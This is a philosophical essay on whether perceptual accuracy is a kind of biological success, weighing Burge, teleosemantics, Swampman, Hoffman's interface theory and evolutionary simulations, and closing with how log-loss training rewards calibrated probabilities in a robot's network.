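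Graham even gives an example that supports Burge better than the rabbit-like animal does. He imagines a creature that evolved from mobile ancestors but can no longer move. It has no predators, takes in nutrients like a plant and reproduces asexually. It still has accurate perceptions, but it doesn't use them, so they add nothing to its fitness and have no biological function. If its perceptions are still accurate or inaccurate, accuracy cannot consist in fulfilling a function.

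How much this example proves depends on whether the creature does perceive its surroundings. A teleosemanticist who counts only recent selection can say that the creature's states stopped representing anything when they stopped being useful. One who also counts ancient selection can say that they still have their old functions. Accuracy and function don't diverge on either view. The example will persuade only readers already confident that the creature perceives its surroundings, and Burge bases that confidence on psychology, not on the mismatch.

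De Sá Pereira argues against Burge that accuracy cannot be separated from fitness, but his example does not support so strong a claim. He describes a tiger that stalks a deer through woodland and keeps track of the deer's size and colour as the distance and the light change. Tigers catch their prey in only about one attempt in five, but without accurate perception they would hardly catch any. The example shows that accuracy helps tigers, which Burge never denied, but something that helps produce a benefit need not be the same thing as the benefit.

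### Perceiving and merely reacting

Burge's remaining argument is that function-based theories erase the boundary between perception and what he calls sensory registration. In sensory registration, a state correlates with something in the environment and has the function of doing so. Plants register light, and Dretske's bacteria register the magnetic field. In perception, a state represents particular things beyond the animal's own surface. If representing a condition just meant having the function of carrying information about it, the bacteria would represent the magnetic field too.

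Burge argues that saying a bacterium's magnets represent oxygen-free mud, and are wrong when somebody holds a bar magnet over the water, adds nothing to an explanation of its behavior. A biologist can explain everything the bacterium does by noting that the magnetic field turns the magnets, the magnets turn the bacterium, and this took its ancestors to places where they could live. De Sá Pereira quotes Burge's phrase that accuracy conditions bring "no empirical traction".

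Burge thinks that a psychologist who studies vision can't leave out accuracy and error. His argument uses perceptual constancies, which he defines as capacities to represent the same attribute or thing "under a wide range of proximal stimulation", meaning whatever reaches the body's surface, such as light on the retina. A cup ten centimetres wide takes up about 5.7 degrees of the visual field at one metre and about 2.9 degrees at two metres. The image shrinks by half, but the cup doesn't look half as wide, because the visual system combines the angle with signs of distance and arrives at roughly the same width both times. If it treats the cup at two metres as being only one metre away, it will wrongly represent the cup as five centimetres wide. To explain this illusion, a psychologist has to refer to the width of the cup as well as to the light on the retina.

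Most of Burge's critics grant that a bacterium differs from a visual system of this kind. The question is whether that difference counts against teleosemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two things a theory of representation has to explain: why a state represents anything at all, and why it has its particular content. The boundary between perception and registration bears on why a state represents at all. A teleosemanticist could therefore add a condition for representation that bacteria don't meet and still explain content in terms of functions.

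Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, takes this approach, combining some of Burge's ideas with a theory that, like Neander's, explains what a state represents by the system that produces it rather than the systems that use it. On his account, a perceptual state must come from a constancy mechanism, and functions still determine what it represents. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, tries to explain why perception represents external objects rather than light waves or retinal images. He thinks even Neander's theory fails to explain this.

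The proposal works only if a constancy mechanism can be defined without the notion of representation, which Burge's definition uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describe the 2015 analysis as rather sketchy and refer readers to Schulte's fuller one from 2021. The example of the cup suggests how such an analysis might go. A constancy mechanism enters the same state in response to objects of the same width at many distances, by combining a signal that varies with the angle and another that varies with the distance. This description mentions correlations and causes but not content. If Burge replies that such a mechanism might still represent nothing, he needs to identify a further feature that vision has and the mechanism lacks.

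Vicente reaches a similar view, pointing out that perception and registration could be different natural kinds and still both be biological kinds. Burge already grants that registration is a matter of biological function, and perception could be too, even though it involves more elaborate computation. De Sá Pereira agrees with Burge that Dretske trivialised representation by extending it to bacteria, and he distinguishes two kinds of sensory state in complex animals. Some have only the function of indicating what reaches the body's surface, while others have the function of tracking the distant causes of that stimulation. A gazelle may flee because of something in the stimulation before it represents a leopard, whereas a tiger has to represent the deer.

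Burge's own theory may also blur the boundary. Morgan argues in *Mindless accuracy* that even plants have states with accuracy conditions of the sort that Burge considers distinctive of minds. If so, the charge applies to Burge as much as to Dretske and gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Accuracy as a natural norm

Burge argues against deflationism that accuracy isn't a kind of biological success. He therefore has to explain why inaccuracy is a failure and not just a difference between a state and the world. He answers that perceptual systems have a representational function, which is to represent accurately, and that this function sets a standard, which he calls a natural norm.

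A norm of this kind applies independently of anyone's "having a positive or negative attitude" towards it, in the words that Vicente quotes. By contrast, a bishop has to move diagonally only because the players have agreed to play chess. A toad has no attitude towards accuracy, but if it can perceive at all, it can perceive inaccurately, and that is a shortcoming by the standard that applies to perception. Standards of biological function are also independent of attitudes, so a heart that stops has failed even if its owner wanted it to stop. Burge's distinctive claim is that accuracy is another such standard, not derived from the biological ones.

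Burge's standard is internal only in that it doesn't depend on practical success, because accuracy is still a relation to the environment. A perception of a cup is accurate only if there is a cup with the size and shape the perception attributes to it, and Burge adds that the cup must be a cause of the perception. An animal may have no way to check any of this, just as the robot could not tell a crate from a painting that produced the same pixels. Burge's view therefore provides no test that a system could run on its own states.

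Burge believes in this norm because psychologists need it. Their explanations start with the pattern of light on the retina and show how the visual system arrives at a perception of something in the world, accurate in some conditions and illusory in others. Biologists instead ask why animals came to have eyes and how eyes benefited them. Burge argues that since accuracy and error are part of what psychologists set out to explain, dropping accuracy conditions from perceptual psychology would mean losing the explanations. He infers that these conditions are real features of perceptual states, not just a convenient way of talking about them.

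Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, objects that this argument assumes what it should prove. Burge relies on a tradition that goes back to the vision scientist David Marr, who took the purpose of vision to be a true description of what is where. Researchers in this tradition mention accuracy in their explanations because they start from that assumption. A rival programme, active vision, assumes that vision is for guiding action. Its engineers can build a surveillance camera that follows a suspect without identifying what it is following. If both programmes succeed, the success of psychology doesn't show that perception has the function of representing accurately.

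Springle also cites the philosopher Kathleen Akins's work on the sense of temperature. An accurate thermometer would register a small rise as a small rise. Human skin doesn't work like this, and Akins argues that its responses have more to do with how warmth or cold is affecting the body. Burge can accept this by classing the skin's responses as registration, but he cannot do the same with vision. His case therefore depends heavily on whether the constancies are capacities for representing the world accurately.

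Springle has experimental evidence here. A 1977 review compared studies by what experimenters had asked people to report. When people reported how large or how slanted a thing *looked*, their answers often fell short of full constancy. When they reported what they believed its real size or shape to be, their answers reached full constancy or overshot it. In 1902 Franz Hillebrand asked people to arrange black cords on a white table so that the cords looked parallel, and they placed the cords farther apart at greater distances. Carl Granrud proposed in 2004 that things beyond about three metres look smaller to both adults and children. He argued that between the ages of five and ten, children learn to reason about the effect of distance and so to judge true size. If Granrud is right, some of the apparent accuracy of vision comes from judgement.

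These results count against the view that vision represents the exact sizes and shapes of things, but they count less against the claim that it partly corrects for distance and angle. In the studies that Springle describes, the shape people reported seeing was closer to the object's real shape than to the shape projected on the eye. Psychologists have to mention the real shape to explain that, and Burge claims only that perceptual systems represent accurately "to within some degree". But he can't dismiss every shortfall in accuracy as a teleosemanticist can. Millikan can point to the rare past successes that explain why a trait exists, as she does for sperm. Burge's notion of representational function doesn't rest on such a history. His evidence for it must come from psychological explanations, so it matters a good deal to his case whether those explanations need to assume that vision aims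 at accuracy.

The frog is a hard case for Burge in this respect. He counts frogs as perceivers, partly because they can locate their prey. But Neander, who reviewed the research on frogs and toads, reports that neuroscientists rarely describe a cell as representing something or mention errors in what it represents. Springle infers that neuroscientists could treat the frog's constancies as an ability to respond stably to changing stimulation. However, Ewert and Ingle, two of the leading experimenters, did write that these animals *recognise* prey. In any case, how scientists talk is weak evidence about what their explanations require. Neither side has shown whether removing talk of accuracy would lose any prediction about frogs, which would be better evidence.

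Neander does find a standard of appropriateness in the research, and Springle bases an alternative on it. She proposes that perceptual states are instructions, not descriptions. An instruction is appropriate if carrying it out would satisfy the need that the action serves. This makes correctness depend on practical success even more directly than teleosemantics does, and it doesn't settle whether the animal in the empty field had an appropriate instruction. If running serves the need to escape, the instruction to run was inappropriate because there was nothing to escape from, but if running also serves the need for exercise, the instruction was appropriate. To decide, Springle would have to say which need is tied to the action, much as Dretske and Millikan have to say which of a state's functions determines its content.

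## Whether a perceiver must have a biological life or history

Burge denies that accuracy is a kind of biological success, but he also holds that an animal's needs and activities help determine what it perceives. The second claim can seem to weaken the first. If a hare's need to escape helps make one of its visual states about foxes, biology seems to have supplied that state's correctness conditions.

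The two claims are compatible, because biology can help determine what a state is about without setting the standard for its success. If a farmer commissions a survey of a field, her need to grow crops explains why it covers the soil, but the survey is right only if it matches the soil, whether or not she ever plants anything. Burge similarly separates perception from its uses in an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*, where he says that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done" (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014).

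### How needs narrow down the subject matter

Animals ate, mated and found their way about long before any of them could perceive, and biologists explain these activities in terms of things like food, mates and obstacles. Burge treats these broad kinds of things as the first candidates for what perception represents. This counts against some candidates philosophers have proposed, such as private sense data, patterns of light on the retina, and collections of undetached rabbit parts. But it doesn't determine any state's specific content. To do that, Burge says, one has to find out what the animal can discriminate, and whether it does so through a perceptual constancy. An animal may perceive a property that played no part in its ancestors' feeding or mating, and may fail to perceive one that did.

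Vicente sees no good reason to give biology this role. He holds that what an animal represents depends on the computations its perceptual systems carry out, and that facts about its way of life only help researchers work out which computations to look for. But computations alone don't determine what an animal represents. A visual system settles on a likely cause for a pattern of light, and which causes are likely depends on the surroundings in which the animal or its ancestors lived. Vicente's objection therefore counts against requiring a perceiver to have biological needs, but not against requiring a history of causal contact with the world.

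It is also unclear how far an animal's needs can narrow down what it represents. A fox that catches a rabbit also catches all of the rabbit's undetached parts, so the fox's need for food gives no reason to prefer one description over the other. Burge has to rely on the fact that biologists explain the hunt by mentioning rabbits. This is open to Fodor's complaint that a frog's snapping can be explained equally well by mentioning flies or small, dark, moving things.

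Peacocke (2014), in *Perception, biology, action, and knowledge*, challenged Burge's biological condition on perception. Burge (2014), in *Reply to Rescorla and Peacocke*, reaffirmed it. He holds that causal relations that fulfil a function of the whole individual, as eating does, "help set a framework" within which perceptual states get their natures. These functions also bring standards of good functioning that apply before an animal represents anything. If needs only help to set the framework, as Burge cautiously puts it, there might be unusual perceivers without any needs.

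One can reject the condition and still accept that perceivers evolved. Crooked Timber's *How Not to Be a Darwinist* describes a different argument, in which Peacocke holds that natural selection is the simplest explanation of how a creature comes to have representational capacities. Unlike an appeal to God or a mad scientist, this explanation doesn't assume that something else already represents. It explains how perceivers came to exist but leaves open whether one could exist without such a history.

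### Swampman

Donald Davidson's Swampman is the best-known test of whether a perceiver needs a history. By chance, particles in a swamp form a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. Swampman walks to the road and steps around a parked car, just as the man would have. Since Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, a selected-effects theorist must say that his states have no functions and that he doesn't see the car, at least at first.

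Burge's principles seem to imply the same verdict. He holds that the causal relations behind perception lie either in an individual's learning or in the evolution of the systems it inherits, and Swampman starts with neither. For example, Burge says that whether people perceive a fire engine as red depends on what has normally caused that perceptual state in them and their ancestors. But he also thinks that how an experience feels depends on the underlying brain state, not on relations to the environment. Swampman could then have the same feeling as a man looking at a fire engine without perceiving anything as red. This makes the verdict easier to believe, because it doesn't imply that Swampman has no inner life.

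A philosopher who follows Peacocke in rejecting the biological condition can say that Swampman sees the car, but only if the account does without past causes as well as needs. It might appeal instead to what Swampman's states are disposed to respond to from now on. That brings back the disjunction problem. If Swampman would go into the same state in front of a cat or a small fox, his dispositions alone don't make the state mistaken when he is looking at the fox.

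According to the blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Papineau defends the teleosemantic verdict on Swampman by comparing teleosemantics with the discovery that water is H₂O. The chemists' claim is about the stuff in actual lakes, so imagining a different chemical that behaves just like water doesn't refute it. In the same way, Papineau thinks that a theory of representation has to account only for representations that actually exist, and Swampman is imaginary. The comparison explains why an imaginary case doesn't refute the theory, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true. Chemists had plenty of other evidence about water, and if Burge is right that psychologists explain perception without mentioning selection, teleosemanticists still need to find evidence for their theory.

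The post also suggests a milder view, that Swampman's thoughts may mean nothing when he first appears but acquire a history of their own as he looks around and his brain adjusts them to fit his surroundings. Dretske and Papineau can accept this because they allow learning to create functions, whereas a theorist who thinks only evolution creates them can't. Burge can say something similar because he counts learning as a source of content. All three would then have to explain how much experience with cars Swampman needs before he can see one.

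Another option is to drop the requirement of a history. The post considers counting a thing as optimised if assuming so predicts its structure well. Swampman's thoughts pass this test, but so does "1+1=2" if drifting gas particles happen to spell it. One reader replies that Swampman's brain contains both a mechanism that produces the message and another that uses it, while the gas contains neither, but admits that without a history, several different users might fit the same state equally well. Millikan and Papineau appealed to history partly to settle which user counts, so a version of their theory that includes Swampman may no longer determine what his states are about.

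### Perceivers without needs

Graham imagines an immobile creature whose accurate perceptions no longer serve any need. Unlike Swampman, it has ancestors that moved around and used their eyes. Selected-effects theorists disagree about the creature, depending on whether they count ancient selection. Burge can say that it perceives. In a passage Graham quotes, Burge holds that perceptual capacities depend partly on causal and practical relations between a perceptual system and its environment, "normally in its evolutionary history", and the creature's ancestors stood in those relations. A philosopher who rejects the biological condition can also say that the creature perceives, without appealing to its ancestors.

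A variation on the example is harder for Burge. Suppose that the creature's ancestors never moved either, and that a series of harmless mutations gave the lineage eyes and a visual system exactly like those of Graham's creature. Passing animals affect the eyes, but no member of the lineage has ever done anything as a result. A selected-effects theorist must deny that these creatures see. Burge's biological condition also suggests that they don't, because their visual states have never had any connection with feeding or fleeing. But his method for deciding which states are perceptual suggests that they do. He asks how psychologists would explain the states, and a psychologist would explain how light leads to each state in the same terms for these creatures as for Graham's.

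The same tension arises for artefacts. Suppose that a camera on a wall, which has no needs, estimates the distance of everything that passes and stores the results in a file that nobody opens. A selected-effects theorist will say that its states have no biological functions, and that any function they have comes from its makers' purposes, as a hammer's does, unless learning has given them functions of their own. For Burge, perception is subject to a natural norm, whereas the camera's makers set its standard. The robot that brakes for obstacles is a slightly better candidate because it navigates, which is one of Burge's basic activities, but it doesn't navigate to meet any need of its own.

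The science that Burge relies on doesn't distinguish eyes from cameras as sharply as he does. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, trace the idea that vision constructs accurate representations to machine vision, whose engineers wanted robots to recover the physical properties of their surroundings. Marr thought of human vision in the same way. If one kind of explanation fits both the eye and the camera, Burge needs a further reason to deny that the camera perceives, and the obvious one is that a camera has no needs. A philosopher who follows Peacocke doesn't have that reason, but doesn't have to conclude that the camera perceives, because it may lack something else that perception requires.

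### Constancy as the mark of perception

For Burge, the mark of perception is constancy, the capacity that lets a perceiver see a cup as the same width as it moves away. In *Origins of Objectivity* he calls constancies "certainly sufficient" for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. They matter to him because the same stimulation at the body's surface could always have had different causes. For example, a sheet of paper that reflects 80% of the light falling on it sends 80 units towards the eye when lit by 100 units. A lump of coal that reflects 4% also sends 80 units when lit by 2,000 units of sunlight. To see the paper as pale and the coal as black, the visual system has to separate the surface's reflectance from the lighting, although the eye receives only their product.

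Ganson and colleagues describe one proposal about how it does this, which Alan Gilchrist and others published in 1999. An important part of the proposal is the rule that the brightest surface in view is white. Suppose that white paper sends 80 units of light to the eye and a grey card sends 40. By this rule, the paper is white and the card is half as reflective. In light ten times as strong, the surfaces send 800 and 400 units, but the ratio is the same, so the card still looks grey. If somebody removes the paper and the card is then the brightest surface in view, the card looks white. The assumption that usually makes vision accurate therefore also explains its errors, and Burge thinks psychologists can't give this sort of explanation without mentioning accuracy.

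Swampman has all the same mechanisms as the man he duplicates. If they were sufficient for perception, he would see the car from the first moment, contrary to what Burge says about causal history. Burge can avoid the contradiction because he defines a constancy as a capacity to *represent* something as the same, so a mechanism without the right background isn't a constancy. But then constancy can't be used to test for representation. To call a mechanism in the camera on the wall a constancy, we would already have to assume that it represents distances.

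Ganson and colleagues doubt that constancy distinguishes perception. People and many animals see how far away things are partly by comparing the images in their two eyes, and the mechanisms that do this are not constancy mechanisms in the psychologists' sense. Burge anticipates this objection and replies that there is a distance constancy, since a red circle and a blue square can look equally far away. Ganson and colleagues accept that perceived distance can stay the same across such differences, but they say that no psychological explanation uses the category of distance constancy Burge describes. If they are right, Burge must either deny that people perceive distance by comparing the two images or give up the claim that constancy is necessary for perception.

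### An objection drawn from Haugeland

In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Adams and Maher argue against the claim that constancy is sufficient for representation. They define a constancy mechanism as a capacity to track one type of distant thing through varying stimulation, without assuming that it represents. Drawing on the philosopher John Haugeland, they argue that something can have this capacity and still represent nothing.

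Adams and Maher first compare a constancy mechanism with shivering. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body's core temperature has dropped too far, and it misindicates if something sets it off in a warm animal. Burge regards shivering as a mere reaction. Adams and Maher argue that a constancy mechanism differs from it only in responding to something further away, and that distance doesn't affect whether a state can be inaccurate. Burge says that constancies separate how things are from the perceiver's own stimulation. This is different from telling reality from appearance, because the image on the retina is as real as the table that causes it. The image isn't an appearance, since it doesn't represent the table as being any way at all.

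Perhaps a response counts as a representation because it stays the same while the image varies. Adams and Maher object that a sphere casts an image of the same shape from every side, so on this view people would represent cubes but not spheres, which would be odd. This objection is weak because a constancy is a capacity of a whole system, and the system that copes with spheres also copes with cubes. But they are right that Burge needs to explain why coping with variation should make a response a representation.

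The second argument uses Haugeland's distinction between original and derivative intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. A secret signal has derivative intentionality because it gets its meaning from an agreement between two people. Such derivation can't go on forever, so some states must have intentionality that doesn't derive from other states. Adams and Maher draw a similar distinction for norms. A window can't respond when someone says it should be shut, but a man who tells himself to shut his mouth can comply. They hold that a state has original intentionality only if it belongs to a system that can change its own behaviour in response to its inaccuracies. Constancy mechanisms regularly misjudge size in predictable ways and can't correct this, so by themselves they are not representational in the original sense.

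Adams and Maher require only that a system be able to respond to errors, not that it correct or even notice every one. They also allow this ability to belong to something larger than the mechanism. Some disputed evidence suggests that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for false alarm calls and reward correct ones. A group that trains its young this way might supply the ability that the visual system lacks.

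The requirement seems to confuse where a norm comes from with who enforces it. A heart that has stopped may be unable to restart itself, but the norm that it should pump doesn't come from the surgeon who restarts it. Likewise, a toad's inability to correct its vision doesn't show that its states get their content from anyone else. Burge can therefore reject the second argument more easily than the first.

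### What a network with constancies would have

Suppose the robot's state *r* rises whenever an obstacle is within two metres, in dim or strong light, whether the crate is pale or dark, and whether it fills the image or only a corner. No single pattern of pixels would then accompany *r*, which would count against the suggestion that *r* stands for a large dark patch and in favour of it standing for something in the room. To respond this consistently, the network would have to exploit regularities that usually hold in such rooms, much as the visual system exploits the fact that the brightest surface is often white. Researchers who identified those regularities could predict where *r* would go wrong.

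A teleosemanticist who follows Schulte would say that *r* now meets the condition that separates perception from registration, but still needs a function to give it content. On Burge's view, the network may meet part of the biological condition. It has a learning history in which real crates affected it through photographs, but it has no needs to help set the framework. Adams and Maher would require more than constancy, because the robot's weights no longer change, and even in training a procedure using other people's labels corrected them. A network that kept learning from errors it detected itself would come closer to meeting their requirement.

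## What fitness and training loss reward

Burge and the teleosemanticists disagree about what accuracy is, but both assume that accurate perception usually helps an animal survive. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators deny this. They argue that natural selection favours perception tuned to an animal's payoffs, and that animals which perceive the world as it is tend to die out. Among the claims they set out to refute is Palmer's remark that vision is useful because it is so accurate, which Graham quotes against Burge.

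If they are right, a long history of success gives no reason to expect accurate states. A trained network can differ from the animal in this respect. Its learning procedure also keeps whatever works, but in training that means whatever lowers the loss, and some losses measure accuracy directly.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways for an animal to choose between things it can sense but not identify for certain. In the paper's model, each state of the world has a fitness value, the number of points the animal gains by choosing something in that state. Each state of the world also produces one of several sensory states, with some probability. The animal knows these probabilities and how common each state of the world is, so it can use Bayes' rule to work out which state of the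 world probably produced a given sensory state.

An animal with the Truth strategy finds the most probable state of the world behind each sensory state, and chooses the option for which that state has the highest fitness. An animal with the Fitness-only strategy averages the fitness of all possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest average.

Their example has three foods and two sensory states, which one can think of as smells:

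| Food | How common | Chance of smell 1 | Chance of smell 2 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Fair | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Plain | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

By Bayes' rule, smell 1 comes from the rich, fair and plain foods with probabilities of 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. For smell 2, the probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. A Truth animal judges each smell by its most probable food, which is fair for smell 1 and plain for smell 2, so it chooses smell 1. This earns it (20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3)/13 = 5 points on average. Smell 2 averages (20 + 4 + 3 × 3)/5 = 6.6 points, so a Fitness-only animal chooses it.

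The theorem generalises the example. Over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, Prakash and colleagues conclude, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

$$\frac{n-3}{n-1}$$

where n is the number of sensory states. The figure is 1/2 for five sensory states and 98% for 101. A dominant strategy does at least as well as its rival whichever of the two its opponent plays, and better in at least one case. In a very large population, this is enough to drive the rival to extinction.

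The theorem counts against acting on a single best guess, but the example doesn't show that accurate information about food is a handicap. Both animals start with the same accurate probabilities. The Truth animal then discards all but the most probable food for each smell, so it ignores a one-in-five chance of a food worth 20 points. An animal that represented the probability of every food accurately and then weighed the payoffs would earn 6.6 points, the same as the Fitness-only animal.

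An animal could also earn 6.6 points with no information about foods if it had an inborn preference for smell 2. The payoffs in the example don't distinguish this animal from the one with accurate probabilities, but a change in its needs would. Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem still holds when the fitness function changes, because the Fitness-only animal then averages the new values. It needs the probabilities of the foods to do that, whereas an animal with only the inborn preference would keep choosing smell 2 whatever its new needs were.

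The figure is also a problem because the proof takes the chance that both strategies favour the same sensory state to be 2/(n − 1), as if their choices were unrelated. Both choices depend on the same fitness function. If fitness changes gradually from one state of the world to the next, and each sensory state covers only a narrow range of those states, the most probable state in a range will have about the average fitness of that range. The two strategies will then gain nearly the same fitness, however many sensory states there are. The theorem does not establish how large the advantage of Fitness-only is.

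Hoffman's group thinks that perception doesn't describe the world at all, and they don't believe that animals infer the state of the world and then apply a fitness function to it. The published version of the paper, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), presents the theorem as a claim about what would follow if perception involved such an inference.

### Perception as an interface

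*The interface theory of perception*, by Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, compares what we perceive to the icons on a computer desktop, which are useful partly because they hide the machine's inner workings. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. Suppose the frog can have only four percepts of salinity. It would do better to use one for the ideal range, another for water slightly off the ideal in either direction, and so on, than to use them for four levels from fresh to very salty. This is because very fresh and very salty water are equally bad for the eggs.

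Hoffman and his collaborators call a code veridical if it preserves order, meaning that one can rank the percepts so that a higher percept always goes with a higher quantity. The frog's better code fails this test because it uses the same percept for both extremes. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez rebuilt their model to compare how useful the two kinds of code are. In the model, an animal sees several resources, each with a value between 0 and 1, through a code of four signals, and always picks the resource with the highest-ranking signal. If usefulness simply rises with the value, the best code preserves order and gives an average usefulness of 0.74. If usefulness peaks in the middle, as with bananas that go from green to yellow to black, the best order-preserving code averages only 0.48, while the best code that follows the peak averages 0.67.

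Part of this gap arises because the animal must always choose the highest-ranking signal. An order-preserving code therefore has to use that signal for everything from the best bananas to the black ones. An animal that could learn to prefer a middle-ranking signal could avoid the black ones.

A code that ignores order doesn't have to misrepresent anything. If one of the frog's percepts stands for water that is bad for eggs, it is correct at both extremes. Whether the percept is ever wrong depends on what it represents, which the model doesn't specify. The same applies to Hoffman's example of an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with a certain kind of brown beer bottle. As Martínez notes, the philosopher Jonathan Cohen replied that the beetle may be correctly representing a shiny brown surface. To say that it misrepresents the bottle as a female, Hoffman needs the kind of theory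 of content that Millikan and Neander disagree about.

The models therefore test which differences in the world an animal's perceptual states preserve, which is narrower than testing whether those states are true. Preserving differences still matters for accuracy, because a frog can't be right about how salty a pool is if it has no states that distinguish salty water from fresh.

### How a second goal changes the result

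Suppose an animal forages in patches that contain 1, 5 or 9 units of something, each equally often, and loses 4 points each time it enters a patch. The animal has two goals at different times. Under goal A, it gains 10 points from a patch with 5 units and nothing from other patches. Under goal B, it gains 10 points only from a patch with 9 units.

An animal that perceives all three quantities enters only the patches where it gains points. Under either goal, it gains 6 points in a third of the patches, an average of 2 points per patch. An animal with only two signals, one for 5 units and one for everything else, also averages 2 points under goal A, because it never needs to tell 1 from 9. Under goal B, it avoids the patches with 5 units and enters the rest. Each of those has an even chance of containing 9 units, so entering gains it 10/2 − 4 = 1 point on average. Since it enters two thirds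 of the patches, it averages only 2/3 of a point per patch.

If goal A were the animal's only goal, both codes would score the same, so selection would favour the two-signal code if maintaining a third signal took away any points. When both goals are equally common, the animal with two signals scores an average of 4/3 points per patch, so selection favours a third signal if maintaining it takes away less than 2/3 of a point per patch.

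The advantage of accuracy depends on perception staying the same while goals change. If the animal could change its code along with its goal, it could separate 5 from the rest under goal A and 9 from the rest under goal B, and two signals would always earn 2.

Berke and colleagues make this assumption explicit. They appeal to the view that perception is *cognitively impenetrable*, meaning that what a person wants or knows doesn't change how things look. For example, the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. The view is controversial, and they claim only that if this view is true, interface theory faces a problem.

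Berke and colleagues tested the idea by simulating evolution in populations of 1,000 agents. Each agent had a code that assigned one of two colours, red or green, to each of eleven quantities. In each of 100 rounds per generation, an agent received a payoff function, worked out which colour was worth more under it, and chose a resource of that colour. Agents with higher totals left more offspring, which inherited their codes with occasional mutations. The simulations left out payoff functions that only rise or only fall with quantity, since these trivially favour order-preserving codes.

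With a single payoff function, an order-preserving code came to dominate in only 8% of the simulations, much as Hoffman would expect. The share rose to 12% with five payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The variety of goals mattered more than their number. With just two goals, order-preserving codes dominated in every simulation when the payoff functions overlapped by about a tenth, and in 91% when they overlapped by about a half.

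Martínez found a similar effect in a model based on bark beetles, which choose trees by smell but also take account of bark colour. In the model, the best strength of smell is 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light ones. A code designed to mark out good smells scores at most 0.44, because a smell that is good on one kind of tree is bad on the other. A code that ranks smells only by strength scores 0.66, provided that the beetle prefers weak smells on dark trees and strong ones on light trees. This advantage disappears when the two ideal strengths are within about 0.15 of each other, because the beetle is then looking for nearly the same smell on both kinds of tree.

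These results depend on payoffs that vary smoothly, so that similar amounts of something usually have similar payoffs. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Hoffman and his collaborators defend counting all payoff functions equally, including wildly irregular ones, and argue that any other weighting would need a justification from the logic of natural selection. Berke and colleagues make the good point in response that an animal would gain nothing from perceiving a quantity if the payoff for one amount gave no indication of the payoff for the next. An animal that perceives salinity probably lives where salinity affects its fitness in a fairly regular way.

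But Berke and colleagues go too far when they conclude that people "perceive the world as it is, after all". The codes that won most often in their simulations split the eleven quantities into a lower and an upper half. Such a code preserves order, but an agent using it can't tell 7 from 11. Berke and colleagues admit that an animal with more dimensions of perception than goals might devote a separate dimension to each goal, and that interface theory might be right about a dung beetle, which may have only one use for its ball of dung.

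Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, describes more exactly what selection favours. He proves that if an animal must use one code for all its tasks, the best code separates two states of the world whenever one of those tasks requires different responses to them. It can merge any other states without making the animal do worse. He calls this ecological veridicality. If some patches contained 3 units and gave no benefit under either goal, the animal could always treat them like patches with 1 unit. When an animal has too few signals to separate everything that matters, the best code drops the distinctions that rarely come up or make little difference.

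So selection for success can produce states that preserve much of the world's structure when goals vary and perception stays the same. But in all of these models, selection acts only on payoffs, and a distinction survives only if some choice depends on it. Burge can accept these results, because in his root mismatch argument he grants that accuracy is useful and denies only that accuracy and usefulness are the same thing.

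### What log loss measures

Prakash and colleagues mention in a footnote that a fitness function differs from a loss function. A fitness function assigns a value to a state of the world without taking the animal's estimate of that state as an input. A loss function compares an estimate with the true state. An animal's estimates can affect its fitness only by changing its behavior, whereas a network's loss depends directly on its estimates.

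The usual loss for a network that classifies things is the log loss. Suppose that the robot's network outputs a probability q that there is an obstacle nearby. The loss is −ln q if the label says that there is one and −ln(1 − q) if it says that there isn't, so a confident wrong answer costs far more than a hesitant one. In general, if p(y) is the true probability of label y for a given image and q(y) is the probability that the network gives it, the expected loss is

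$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y) + \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the label, which depends on the images and not on the network. The second is the KL divergence of the network's probabilities from the true ones. This divergence is never negative, so the expected loss is lowest when the divergence is zero, that is, when the network's output for each image matches the true conditional probabilities.

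For scenes in which the chance of an obstacle is 0.7, the entropy is about 0.611 nats. The table shows what various outputs would cost:

| Output q | KL divergence | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.022 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.778 | 1.389 |

If the robot brakes whenever q is above 0.4, it brakes in every row, and the numbers of collisions and needless stops don't change from row to row. These outputs would therefore do equally well under selection on the robot's driving, but 0.7 has the lowest log loss.

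Statisticians call a loss *strictly proper* if only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. Not every loss is strictly proper. Prakash and colleagues note that if a loss penalises all wrong answers equally, the best policy is to name the most probable state, and getting its probability right brings no further gain. Engineers could also train the robot by counting collisions, and it would then be in much the same position as the animal in the patches.

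Burge's premise that selection rewards only practical value therefore doesn't transfer unchanged to a network trained on log loss. A hare's accurate perception of a fox contributes to its fitness only by helping it run away. The network's expected loss, however, is low to the extent that its output matches the true probabilities, so the match isn't a means to low loss. Lowering the loss may also count as practical success, since engineers chose it for their own purposes, but the loss they chose still measures accuracy. Similarly, an exam can test whether answers are true even if the student studies only to pass and the examiner sets it only for the fee.

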